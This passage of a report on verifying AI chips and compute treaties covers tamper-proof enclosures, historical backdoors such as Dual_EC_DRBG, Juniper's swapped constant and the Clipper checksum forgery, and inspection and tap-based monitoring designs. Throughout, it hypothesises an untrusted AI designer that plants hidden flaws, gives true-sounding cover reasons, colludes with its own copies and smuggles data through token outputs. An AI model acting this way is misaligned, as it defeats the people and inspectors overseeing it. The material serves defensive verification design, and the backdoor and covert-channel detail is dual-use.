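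Enclosures for AI servers are at a much earlier stage. The flexHEG studies describe one, and the programme that IFP proposes would build a prototype, but neither enclosure has a field record like the 4758's. AI servers are also harder to enclose than the small processor in the 4758, which rarely needed attention, because they produce far more heat and have parts that wear out.

TEE.fail shows that such an enclosure might have to contain more than the AI chip. The researchers attached their device to the main processor's memory, which is outside the AI chip, so a seal around that chip alone would have stayed intact. If a mechanism relies on the main processor, the enclosure has to protect that processor and its memory too.

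Technicians would have to open a sealed server enclosure for ordinary repairs. If 5 percent of 10,000 servers needed a repair inside the enclosure each year, the 500 legitimate openings would each give a dishonest technician a chance to add something. An inspector could attend every repair and apply a new seal, or the owner could return the whole unit to a trusted workshop. Putting a separate security chip in its own small enclosure would avoid most of these openings, because technicians could replace the server's memory without opening the chip's enclosure.

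Before relying on any of these designs, a government could repeat the Los Alamos tests on them. It would give sample enclosures to several teams, let them practise opening them for months, and then mix the opened units with untouched ones. Inspectors would have to pick out the opened units using only the time and equipment they would have in a real data centre.

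## Past cases of security equipment from distrusted designers

Tests like those at Los Alamos show whether an outsider can get into a sealed box, but they reveal little about a way in that only the designer knows. Governments and companies have faced that danger with a random-number generator and an encryption chip, both from an intelligence agency, and with measuring equipment for inspections between nuclear powers. The designers were all human, so applying these cases to an AI designer requires inference.

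### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers collect a little physical randomness and use a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. In June 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The standard listed only NIST authors. Reviewers could see the whole algorithm, including two constants called P and Q, but not how Q was chosen.

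P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of P gives sP, which is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. In each round it outputs the first coordinate of sQ, leaving out 16 of the 256 bits, and takes the first coordinate of sP as its next state.

Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. After seeing one output, they try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to recover sQ. They then calculate

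d·(sQ) = s·(dQ) = sP,

which gives them the next state and therefore every later output.

The same trick works with ordinary numbers. Let Q = 5 and d = 7, so P = 35. If the state is 9, the output is 9 × 5 = 45 and the next state is 9 × 35 = 315. Someone who knows d can get 315 from 7 × 45 without knowing the state was 9. Anyone can find d here by dividing 35 by 5, but the equivalent division on the curve is practically impossible. Whoever chooses the points doesn't need to do that division, because they can pick d first and calculate one point from the other.

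#### How the standard survived

In October 2004, John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints the answer from Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop that summer. Johnson said Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who held that private key could calculate d. Johnson also said that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q more openly and had forbidden him to discuss it in public.

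Two employees of the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to a standards committee the same year. Shumow and Ferguson made it public in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had tested the attack with a Q of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment. They accused nobody because they could not know whether the designer had kept d. They suggested fixing the generator by leaving out more of each output or by generating a new random Q for each copy. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, published that November, Schneier (2007) advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances.

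NIST kept Dual EC in the standard anyway and wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. The NSA had told the standards committee that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and that existing devices needed them. Kelsey recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the danger "didn't seem like a real threat" in the committee. As a compromise, the standard let users generate their own points, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a generator with other points could not get the government's security certificate.

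Most cryptographers thought the matter was settled because they assumed nobody would use Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But RSA Security had made it the default random number generator in a commercial library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly suggested that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then told everyone to stop using Dual EC, almost nine years after Kelsey's question and six years after the public warning.

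#### A good reason for a bad change

A March 2007 revision to Dual EC shows why the company should be careful about accepting explanations in place of evidence. In the original version, users could mix extra input into the state between requests, which often stopped the attack. The revision added one more update of the state at the end of each request. The official reason was to protect the latest random number if someone later stole the state. The update did that, but it also made the attack work again for anyone who could guess the extra input. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have given the same protection without helping the attacker. An AI that gave the official reason for the extra update would have been telling the truth, even though the update also helped the attacker.

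Formal verification would not have exposed the weakness either, because the fault is in the specification.

### What happened at Juniper

In October 2008, Juniper Networks added Dual EC to its NetScreen routers, which encrypt traffic between distant networks. Juniper used its own value for Q and never showed how it had chosen that value. In 2013, the company assured customers that a second, ordinary generator processed Dual EC's output before anything else used it.

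*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examined dozens of versions of the routers' software and found that the second generator never ran. Its code was in a loop that stopped once a counter passed 31. A routine that ran just before the loop used the same counter and left it at 32, so the routers used raw output from Dual EC. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the flaw. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that code also overlooked the shared counter.

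The 2008 release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, the random numbers that the routers send unencrypted at the start of a connection. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of one output to recover the state, so the old length would have blocked the attack. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from the longer numbers. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes, and Juniper has declined to explain them. A specification for the security block could easily limit the length of every random number that the chip reveals. The 128-bit numbers in Petrie's off-switches, for example, are only 16 bytes long.

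In 2012, an unknown intruder changed Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another point. Anyone who knew the secret number for the new Q could read customers' traffic. The intruder had to change only a constant and the expected result of a self-test. The output looked as random as before, so testing it could not have revealed the swap. Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015. The company's first repair only restored the old Q, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' results.

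AI chips would contain similar constants, such as the public key that a chip uses to check licences or updates. Anyone who can replace that key can issue licences or updates that the chip will accept. People should therefore keep their own list of approved constants, away from the AI and the source code, and check the finished firmware and layout against it.

### The Clipper chip

The US government announced Clipper in April 1993, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen in with legal authority. The NSA had designed it and kept most of the details secret. Each chip had its own key, which two agencies could reconstruct by combining their shares. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its 32-bit serial number, the key for that call in encrypted form (80 bits) and a 16-bit checksum. Police who intercepted the field could obtain the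 chip's key from the agencies and decrypt the call.

To stop users from getting the strong encryption without the police access, the receiving chip decrypted nothing until it had received a valid field. But it did not have the sender's chip key, so it could not check whether the encrypted call key was genuine. It could check only the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could feed random fields to a chip until it accepted one, then send that field with the call. The other telephone would work normally, and the police would find nothing useful in the field.

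#### What the official review covered

The government had invited five outside experts to examine the secret design. They met for three days in June 1993 and three in July, worked separately in between, and published their findings on July 28. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) covers only Skipjack, the cipher inside the chip. The experts had been briefed on the 128-bit field but left it and the rest of the system to a later report, because the government was still designing parts of the system.

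They had no time to evaluate even the cipher on the NSA's scale, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested it. They also devised some tests of their own and ran them at the NSA with help from its staff. They concluded that nobody was likely to break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years, and they saw no significant risk of a shortcut, but these findings did not cover the checksum.

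#### How an outsider found the weakness

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a related chip without ever seeing the secret design. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that the NSA supplied the chip on a plug-in card and agreed to let him publish what he found. The chip rejected a field made for an earlier call's key, and it rejected a valid field if he changed any single bit. But after about 65,536 attempts, he found a false field that it accepted.

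Blaze wrote up the result in April 1994, a year after Clipper was announced. On June 2, smb (1994) posted a summary, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, with Blaze's permission. It also mentions a cruder method, in which two altered devices communicate only with each other and don't follow the rules at all. NIST (1994) replied that Clipper had still met its basic design objective.

Clipper soon faded away. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a stronger checksum because a central database of keys would attract thieves and special hardware was expensive, while software could encrypt at almost no cost.

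The short checksum may have been an ordinary compromise. The three parts fill the 128 bits exactly, so a longer checksum would have required a longer field or shorter serial numbers. An AI could give the same reason for using a short check in a licensing scheme for AI chips. If the check were 16 bits long and a chip's owner could try a thousand forged licences a second, the chip would accept one after about a minute on average.

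Opponents of the Chip Security Act have compared it to the Clipper chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, answers that location checks need no new hardware, cannot read anyone's data, and leave companies in control of a public process. These differences matter for privacy, but they do not show whether a chip's owner can get past the check. In Clipper's case, that became clear only when an outsider had a sample to experiment on.

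### Measuring equipment for nuclear inspections

Inspectors can identify a nuclear warhead by its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Since the late 1980s, laboratories have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the light depends on the measurement. A device that monitors a rival's AI data centre would also have to satisfy both sides.

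In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian inspectors a green light on a device that the hosts had built and controlled. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), one inspector said the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

#### Joint design and random selection

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, since the other could alter it afterwards. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that gives both sides a private examination:

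1. Both sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector's experts take the second copy apart in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the first copy together at the host's site.
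6. They use it for the inspection.

Suppose the host offers ten copies and has secretly altered five. The fraud succeeds only if the inspector uses an altered copy and takes an unaltered one home. The chance of this is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent, and altering any other number of copies would lower it. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best chance falls to about 13 percent. Both figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered copy.

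MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues caution in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection moves the work of checking the equipment to a place where the inspector has more time and better access, but does not remove the need for it. Both sides must also ensure that nobody alters or swaps either copy after the choice, which is difficult for a large machine deep inside the host's country. As of 2012, Los Alamos had only partly demonstrated joint development.

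A newer method could reveal changes made while the host had the equipment. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) record how a radiation detector responds to a secret sequence of random settings, including different system times. After the host returns the detector, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the results, allowing for the randomness of radioactive decay. In one of two test attacks, hidden code duplicated 10 percent of the detected gamma rays during the hour of the inspection, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its material would look complete. The method detected both attacks. It would not expose a flaw introduced by the original designer, because the first recording would already include the flaw's effects.

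#### A processor from the 1970s

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, about a tenth as many as one of Petrie's off-switch blocks. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

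The processor's age is also a reason to trust it. Its makers could hardly have hidden a flaw meant to defeat an inspection device invented decades later, and any accidental flaw would have had to go unnoticed in one of the most closely studied chips in the world. The processor runs at only about a million clock cycles a second, so an attacker would also struggle to fit a hidden program into it.

The device sorts the detected gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those of a reference object. Its program takes up about 4,000 bytes. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. One measurement takes two to three minutes.

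Kütt and Glaser tested their prototype on laboratory radiation sources, not warheads. The prototype also needs newly designed circuit boards, with a ready-made high-voltage module, and these lack the protection that the 6502 processor's age provides. An inspector would still have to confirm that the processor is a genuine 6502, and Kütt and Glaser suggest using X-ray microscopy to do so. The reference measurement is itself secret, so both sides would have to agree on how to store it.

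Such a processor could work for a simple usage log, but it is too slow for the location check described earlier. Even if it needed only 100,000 clock cycles to sign the landmark's number, signing would take a tenth of a second and add 15,000 kilometres to the radius of possible locations.

#### What decades of work achieved

Inspectors did use jointly accepted equipment under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, but it was much simpler. They could count neutrons with a standard detector, mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material. If they supplied the detector, they had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination while the inspectors watched. The inspectors' own checks were mostly limited to whether the detector responded to a known radiation source.

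Nobody has achieved the same for measurements of actual warheads. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, describe 30 years of continuous research, including US expert groups set up in 1999 and 2000. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser concluded that this research had produced no viable and widely accepted system, and in 2024 Vavrek and colleagues still described the inspector's side of the problem as unsolved. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns that information barriers and seals are especially likely to make people feel safer without making them safer.

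Part of the difficulty comes from the secrecy around warheads, because inspectors are not allowed to see the data that would prove the device reports accurately. The arms-control record is therefore more discouraging for flexHEGs, which read an AI company's secret models and data, than for location checks, which reveal no such secrets.

### Applying this to an AI designer

The company can ask the AI to explain every constant in the security block, but a plausible explanation should not be enough. Replacing the constant is safer. An honest designer of Dual EC would have lost nothing if NIST had generated a new Q by a public rule, such as computing it from the digest of a published sentence. If the AI objects to a replacement, or the block stops working, that constant deserves a closer look. People should also choose the sentence themselves. If the AI chose it, and one constant in a million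 were weak in a way that only the AI recognised, the AI could try about a million sentences to find one that produced a weak constant.

Old, simple parts also offer some protection because, as with an old compiler, no AI can have tampered with them. But an AI might recommend an old part because it knows of a flaw that nobody else has noticed, so people should choose which old part to use.

People outside the NSA found the problem with Dual EC before NIST published the standard, and two of them explained it publicly about a year after publication. Open review still failed because nobody with the power to withdraw the standard treated an unexplained constant as reason enough to do so. A government could decide in advance that reviewers may reject any choice the designer can't justify, without having to show bad intent. Any samples it gives to outsiders should contain the whole system, not just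 the cipher.

Random selection must be adapted because a flaw in the design is in every copy. The company could ask for ten separate designs, pick one at random for manufacture and have experts study three of the others in depth. If the AI had put a different flaw in each design, and each study had an even chance of finding its flaw, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three studies found nothing. If the AI used the same well-hidden flaw every time, the extra studies would help much less.

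An AI might give reviewers less time than human designers did. The experts on Skipjack took 37 days from their first meeting to their report, and the NSA told them that many of its own evaluators had spent at least a year on the cipher. Verkor's agent took twelve hours to produce a design, and an AI working at that pace could deliver 74 designs in 37 days. The company does not have to accept them all, but it would need the discipline to hold finished designs for review while a competitor sends its own to the factory.

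The comparison with arms control is weakest if both sides use the same AI. Joint design works because each side's experts want to find whatever the other side has hidden. If the host uses an AI to design a device and the inspector uses a copy of that AI to review it, the copy may not want to find what the first one hid. The two copies could cooperate without exchanging a message. Anyone who planted a master key in Dual EC would have had to store the secret number and pass it on to the people who would use it. An AI could instead derive the number from a rule that any copy would think of, and a copy on the other side could then work out the same number. Using a separate model for each government would reduce this risk but not remove it. People from both sides could also roll dice to choose the few numbers that the rest of the security depends on.

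## Expert analyses of how much any one chip must be trusted

Rolling dice can choose a few of the numbers the chips use, but someone still has to design the chips. Several expert groups have analyzed how much two rival governments would have to trust those chips. They disagree about whether to make the chips trustworthy or to arrange the monitoring so that the two governments never have to trust the same chip.

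### Six layers of verification

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They reviewed existing research and interviewed 18 experts from fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, who were asked to point out errors and gaps in the study's findings or to answer narrower technical questions. They also looked for ways to defeat each method of checking compliance. The study covers only AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

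A government would have to establish that a company's reports about its computing are accurate, that the reported work follows the rules, that known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat has to get past only the weakest of these checks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers, each of which could cover all four:

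1. Security features inside the AI chips sign records of what the chips compute.
2. Network taps, which are separate devices, record data that passes between chips or servers.
3. Sensors measure power use and similar quantities, while trusted chips re-run parts of the reported work.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

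The researchers outlined a countermeasure for every way they thought of to circumvent these layers. But they conclude that people will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research advances considerably. Open problems include matching a scanned layout to the RTL, building tamper-proof server enclosures, and working out from network traffic which program a group of chips ran. The other three layers could start with little preparation, though their reliability is unclear.

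Whistleblowing and interviews work because large groups find it hard to keep secrets. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's masks, because the change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. By inference, an AI designer would remove much of this protection, because an AI that puts a flaw in the original design needs no human accomplice and no later change to the masks. The engineers who approved the design could honestly tell an interviewer that they knew of nothing wrong.

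### What an untrusted designer adds

Baker and colleagues list what gets harder when the chip's designer is untrusted as well as the factory. They were writing about companies and rival states, but the difficulties come from the designer's control over files and keys, so the same problems should arise when the designer is an AI.

A chip's designer usually influences how the chip gets its secret key, and normally holds the key that signs firmware updates. Someone else must therefore generate the chip's key, and the government must be able to revoke the designer's signing key. The company in the opening example can avoid part of this problem by never giving the AI a signing key. It should also create the chip's keys on equipment that the AI did not program. The AI still designs the revocation circuit, so the company needs a proof that the chip never accepts an update signed with a revoked key.

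The approved design may also contain a backdoor, which inspectors who compare the chip with that design would miss.

Attestation is also vulnerable, because the designer usually supplies the list of expected firmware digests. If the designer puts the digest of malicious firmware on the list, every chip running that firmware passes. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides produce the list together by emulating a correct start-up in a protected environment. A single company may only need to compile the reviewed firmware itself and calculate the digest from the result.

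Finally, the designer may understate how fast the chip is. Suppose the data sheet gives 10^15 operations a second but the chip can do 1.25 × 10^15. An auditor who multiplies the stated speed by the running time would calculate that 10,000 such chips did 8.64 × 10^25 operations over 100 days. They could have done 1.08 × 10^26, enough to cross a reporting threshold of 10^26. Inspectors can compare the chip with a known one, or count its arithmetic units under a microscope and measure its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

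Baker and colleagues doubt that security features in current AI chips can withstand such a designer. A hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. These modules only protect secrets, so they should be easier to secure than an AI chip. A flaw in the silicon could also be expensive, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

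### How soon the technology could be ready

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings reflect the most advanced published version of each mechanism, and where sources disagreed, the paper used the more cautious assessment. It rated cloud providers' billing records as deployable now. It rated the mechanisms that treaties need most, such as meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and limits built into the hardware, as the least mature. The paper repeats an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

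Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), are more optimistic about devices outside the AI chip. They think focused work might produce such devices in as little as several months, and a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. These devices don't need the newest manufacturing process, so rival states could build them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues see no way to check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and no known way to prove that two such chips are identical.

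These timetables differ partly because "network tap" refers to very different devices. A tap at the edge of a data centre handles ordinary network traffic. Baker and colleagues also consider taps between individual AI chips, where data moves at terabytes a second through proprietary connections that would need redesigning. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

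Devices that attach to existing servers also avoid the four-year wait for new chips to spread, a practical reason to prefer them even if AI makes chip design fast.

### Making the chip trustworthy

In the flexHEG studies, Petrie and colleagues call for an open monitoring chip that everyone can check. Petrie and Aarne argue that this openness is more realistic for a separate guarantee processor than for an AI chip, because the processor can be smaller and slower, and publishing its design doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

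The enclosure is harder to check than the processor's logic, so Aarne and Petrie expect that rival states might have to design it together from scratch. The states could also nest several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, giving it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not let a bloc build its rival's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing could let the builder restrict the rival's chips.

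The proposal also covers production. Factory machines might make only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Inspectors would examine in detail about one in every 1,000 finished devices, which gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Customers would receive devices at random, so nobody could arrange to buy the altered ones.

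If it worked, such a chip could monitor computation directly and enforce a limit even where no inspector is present. Most objections concern how hard it is to prove that a chip contains nothing hidden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

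This objection is strongest for large chips made on new processes and weaker for a small, open security chip such as the Baochip-1x. The production controls, such as a trusted factory, do not protect against a flaw that an AI put in the approved design.

### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies risks from AI, recommends giving up on the idea of general-purpose processors that rival states both trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies, and that each side distrusts every chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. The proposed system works with existing AI hardware. Each side relies on its own small processors, and both sides inspect the optical parts that connect them.

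In the steps below, the host owns the data centre and the inspector represents the rival government.

1. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure that data can enter or leave a group of AI servers only through monitored cables.
2. A simple tap, built for the inspector, calculates digests of the traffic. Only the digests leave the data centre.
3. A glass splitter copies the light that carries the digests. The host recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
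4. A device belonging to the host converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at fixed times. This removes messages hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets the inspector's device check that the host changed nothing.
5. The host keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was for.
6. Later, the inspector picks digests at random and sends the choice over a one-way link to a sealed computer room in the data centre.
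7. The host supplies the matching traffic. Separate computers, trusted by the host, the inspector and a third party, check it against the digests, repeat the reported AI work and test whether it followed the rules.
8. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree, and both sides see it.

The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which people can inspect under a microscope. It contains no logic in which to hide a program.

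Suppose the host secretly trains a model and sends it out disguised as answers from an approved chatbot. If the inspector picks some of that traffic to check, the computers in the sealed room run the chatbot on the recorded questions and get answers that differ from the ones the host sent. The taps are there to stop the host from getting the results of secret training out unnoticed, but they do not prevent the training itself.

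#### Random numbers and fast chips

A host could also hide data in the fields of network messages that ordinary software fills with random numbers. In the version that Cankaya and colleagues designed in detail, a device overwrites these fields with numbers that the host and the inspector generate together. Each side first commits to a number, for example by sending a digest of it, and then reveals the number. The device combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the host's number is 0110 and the inspector's is 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other's number is unpredictable.

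Repeating AI work takes fast chips, which the inspector may not trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of Cankaya's paper open to readers' comments, describes a design in which a small trusted processor gives a fast chip the inputs without the answer the host reported. The small processor then compares the fast chip's answer with the host's. A dishonest fast chip therefore cannot simply copy the expected answer. Like the slow chip in *Verifiable ASICs*, the small processor controls a faster one that nobody has to trust.

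#### The case against taps

Nobody has yet tested the full system in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other teams have built devices that clean network traffic at full speed, but these rely on one party trusting the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

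The largest known gap is in the AI's own answers. The same model can give slightly different results when someone repeats a calculation, because the order of additions affects rounding. An inspector who tolerates these differences leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits can be hidden in each token, a short piece of text produced by the model. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the host controls every answer.

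Exact repetition would close the gap, and Cankaya reports that many systems that run trained models already give identical results under fixed conditions. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* accepts this but argues that training is harder to repeat exactly. Others expect AI inspectors to raise many false alarms, which a host could use to explain away real violations. Cankaya lists telling errors from cheating as an open question and says both sides would need to agree on a procedure for investigating alarms.

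The system also covers only data centres that the inspector knows about. Cankaya agrees with a reader that it therefore needs reliable tracking of AI chips, but leaves that problem to others. So taps could replace many functions of a usage log in a known data centre, with the host's cooperation, but they could not locate a smuggled chip or refuse it a licence. For those purposes, some chip must still hold a key or enforce a limit by itself, and the flexHEG authors' methods for making that chip trustworthy remain relevant.

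### When one AI designs both devices

The two strategies overlap, because Aarne and Petrie also suggest passing every output through processors from two blocs. Both versions work only if the processors don't share a flaw. The strategies were proposed for devices built by rival governments or their suppliers, so applying them to an AI designer, as the rest of this section does, is an inference.

Suppose each of two devices has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and the comparison fails only if both are. If the devices are independent, the chance is

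0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If one AI designed both, it could put the same flaw in each. Whatever makes it sabotage one device would probably make it sabotage the other, so the chance that both are compromised may stay near 1 percent. The second device would then add cost but hardly any protection.

Partial overlap already does most of the damage. Suppose a tenth of each device's 1 percent risk comes from causes that affect both, such as a purchased circuit or a mistake in their common specification. The chance of a joint failure is then

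0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 925. A third device with the same shared causes would improve this only to about one in 1,000. With three fully independent devices, it would be one in a million. Removing a shared cause is therefore worth more than adding another device.

In these figures, compromise is a matter of chance. But an attacker who has copies of both devices can search for a weakness in each, as happened when one false proof passed two separately written Lean checkers through unrelated bugs. Independence makes the attack harder, but not necessarily by as much as the multiplication suggests.

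Comparing outputs does not stop leaks. If either device can leak a secret by itself, using two raises the chance of a leak from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Cankaya deals with this by having the host watch and re-time everything that leaves. A hidden radio signal would still have to get past the sensors and guards around the building.

A shared designer could defeat the joint random number procedure, even though the procedure is sound. Suppose one AI designed both sides' generators, and the host learns how to predict the inspector's. The host expects the inspector's next number to be 1011 and wants to send out the message 0110. It commits to 1101, which combines with 1011 to give 0110. Both sides followed the rules, and the result may look random if the host encrypted the message first.

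Existing prototypes provide little evidence of whether diverse designs would withstand such an attack. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points to *N-Variant Systems*, which runs different versions of a program and releases output only when they agree. The overview also describes *SAFER PATH*, a design meant to compute safely despite suspected hardware trojans. The design relies on physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one reprogrammable chip. Aircraft and railways have long used redundant computers, but mostly to tolerate faults rather than resist sabotage.

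Before relying on two AIs to check each other, a company could measure part of the overlap between them by giving both the same 100 design tasks. If each fails ten tasks and their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about one failed task in common. If they have six in common, they are poor checks on each other. A low number would be encouraging, but it would not show whether the AIs would plant the same deliberate flaw.

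### What to leave to an AI

In ordinary security practice, different people do the design and the check. Petrie and Aarne keep the guarantee processor and its enclosure separate partly so that different parties can design and make them. A company that uses an untrusted AI should apply the same rule to the design files, so the AI that writes a circuit should not also write the circuit's specification, choose the expected results or build the device that checks the circuit against them.

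The table divides the work in a monitoring system on this basis.

| Part | Who could design it | What would expose a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Digest circuit in a tap | An untrusted AI | A proof against the published digest function, or a second tap from another designer |
| Circuit that overwrites message fields | An untrusted AI | Both sides compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Software that repeats AI work | An AI unrelated to the one that wrote the host's software | A small trusted processor compares the results |
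| Device that compares results | People, with a separate team for each side | People can read and prove the whole design |
| Random-number generators | Separate teams for each side | Physical testing, but no test of the output is enough |
| Keys, constants and expected firmware digests | People | People generate or recalculate them independently |
| Software that judges whether work broke a rule | People, with help from several unrelated AIs | Sometimes nothing, because the right answer is disputed |

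The digest circuit is the best candidate for an AI to design because it has exactly one correct output for every input. But the host's own check of the digests is not enough. The AI could hide a trigger that makes the tap replace the digest of forbidden traffic with the digest of harmless traffic. A dishonest host would notice but keep quiet, then supply the harmless traffic when asked. The inspector therefore needs a proof covering every input, or a second tap from a designer that would not build in the same flaw.

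Software that repeats AI work can be long and complicated, and its errors usually produce answers that don't match the host's. But if the same AI wrote the host's software, it could put the same shortcut in both programs, and their answers would still match. Having an unrelated AI write one of the programs reduces this risk. People can also run some of the work on a slow, simple program of their own.

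People should write the comparing device themselves because everything else depends on it and it can be small. Cankaya mentions an earlier design, *TrustGuard*, in which a small circuit repeats a faster processor's arithmetic before releasing the results. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code. At 50 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 71 hours to read it, which is less than two weeks of work, so an AI would save little time. Each side should have its own team write a version, and an AI could then try to break both.

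The software that judges compliance is the hardest part to entrust to an untrusted AI. Whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud often has no definite answer, unlike whether a model is on an approved list. The conversation could also contain instructions aimed at the AI that reads it. An untrusted AI could sort such cases for human review, but it could leave out important ones, so people would have to examine a random sample of the cases it passed over, chosen without its help.
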